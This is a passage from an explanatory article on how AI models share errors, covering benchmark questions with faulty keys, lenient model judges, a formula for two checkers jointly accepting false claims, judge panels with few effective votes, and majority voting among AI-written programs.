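| Graduate science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 |
| Graduate science, written answers | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

The counts are small, and a question that every model "fails" may have a faulty reference answer. The two science rows are the most informative, because the 79 questions also appeared in the multiple-choice test. Removing the options raised the models' average error rate from 34% to 49%, although the subject matter stayed the same. In a multiple-choice test, a question that no model can answer may go unnoticed, because if 50 models guess among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right.

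### Checking one model with another

Shared mistakes make a model judge too lenient. Kim and colleagues simulated judges that used their own answers as the answer key. These judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they overstated the accuracy of weaker models. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

Like other grading mistakes, errors that a judge shares with the model it grades can distort comparisons between tasks. If a model's true error rate is 20% in both law and history, and the judge shares three-quarters of its mistakes in law and a quarter in history but never rejects a correct answer, the measured error rates will be 5% in law and 15% in history.

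Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, with 0 meaning no correlation. If the first model accepts 10% of false claims, the results for different checkers are:

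| False claims the checker accepts | Correlation | Both accept, out of 1,000 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 37 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 28 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 25 |

A checker from another company may therefore help less than a more accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, mostly by reading their internal activity rather than their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and that share rose slightly with a second way of reading the models.

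They also propose a check that needs no answer key. A user can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error. But the check finds nothing if both models consistently answer that 61 is larger.

Adding more models has limited value too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. A majority vote of 15 independent models, each with 75% accuracy, would have been right 98% of the time.

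Voting works somewhat better for programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that combining five programs reduced the failure rate from 12% to 9%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen by more than twice as much.

Human programmers share mistakes as well. In a 1986 experiment, 27 people separately wrote a program from the same specification for a missile-launch system, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the failures were independent.

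Even so, taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The person who wrote an ambiguous sentence can explain what it was supposed to mean, which can't be determined by adding more programs to the vote.
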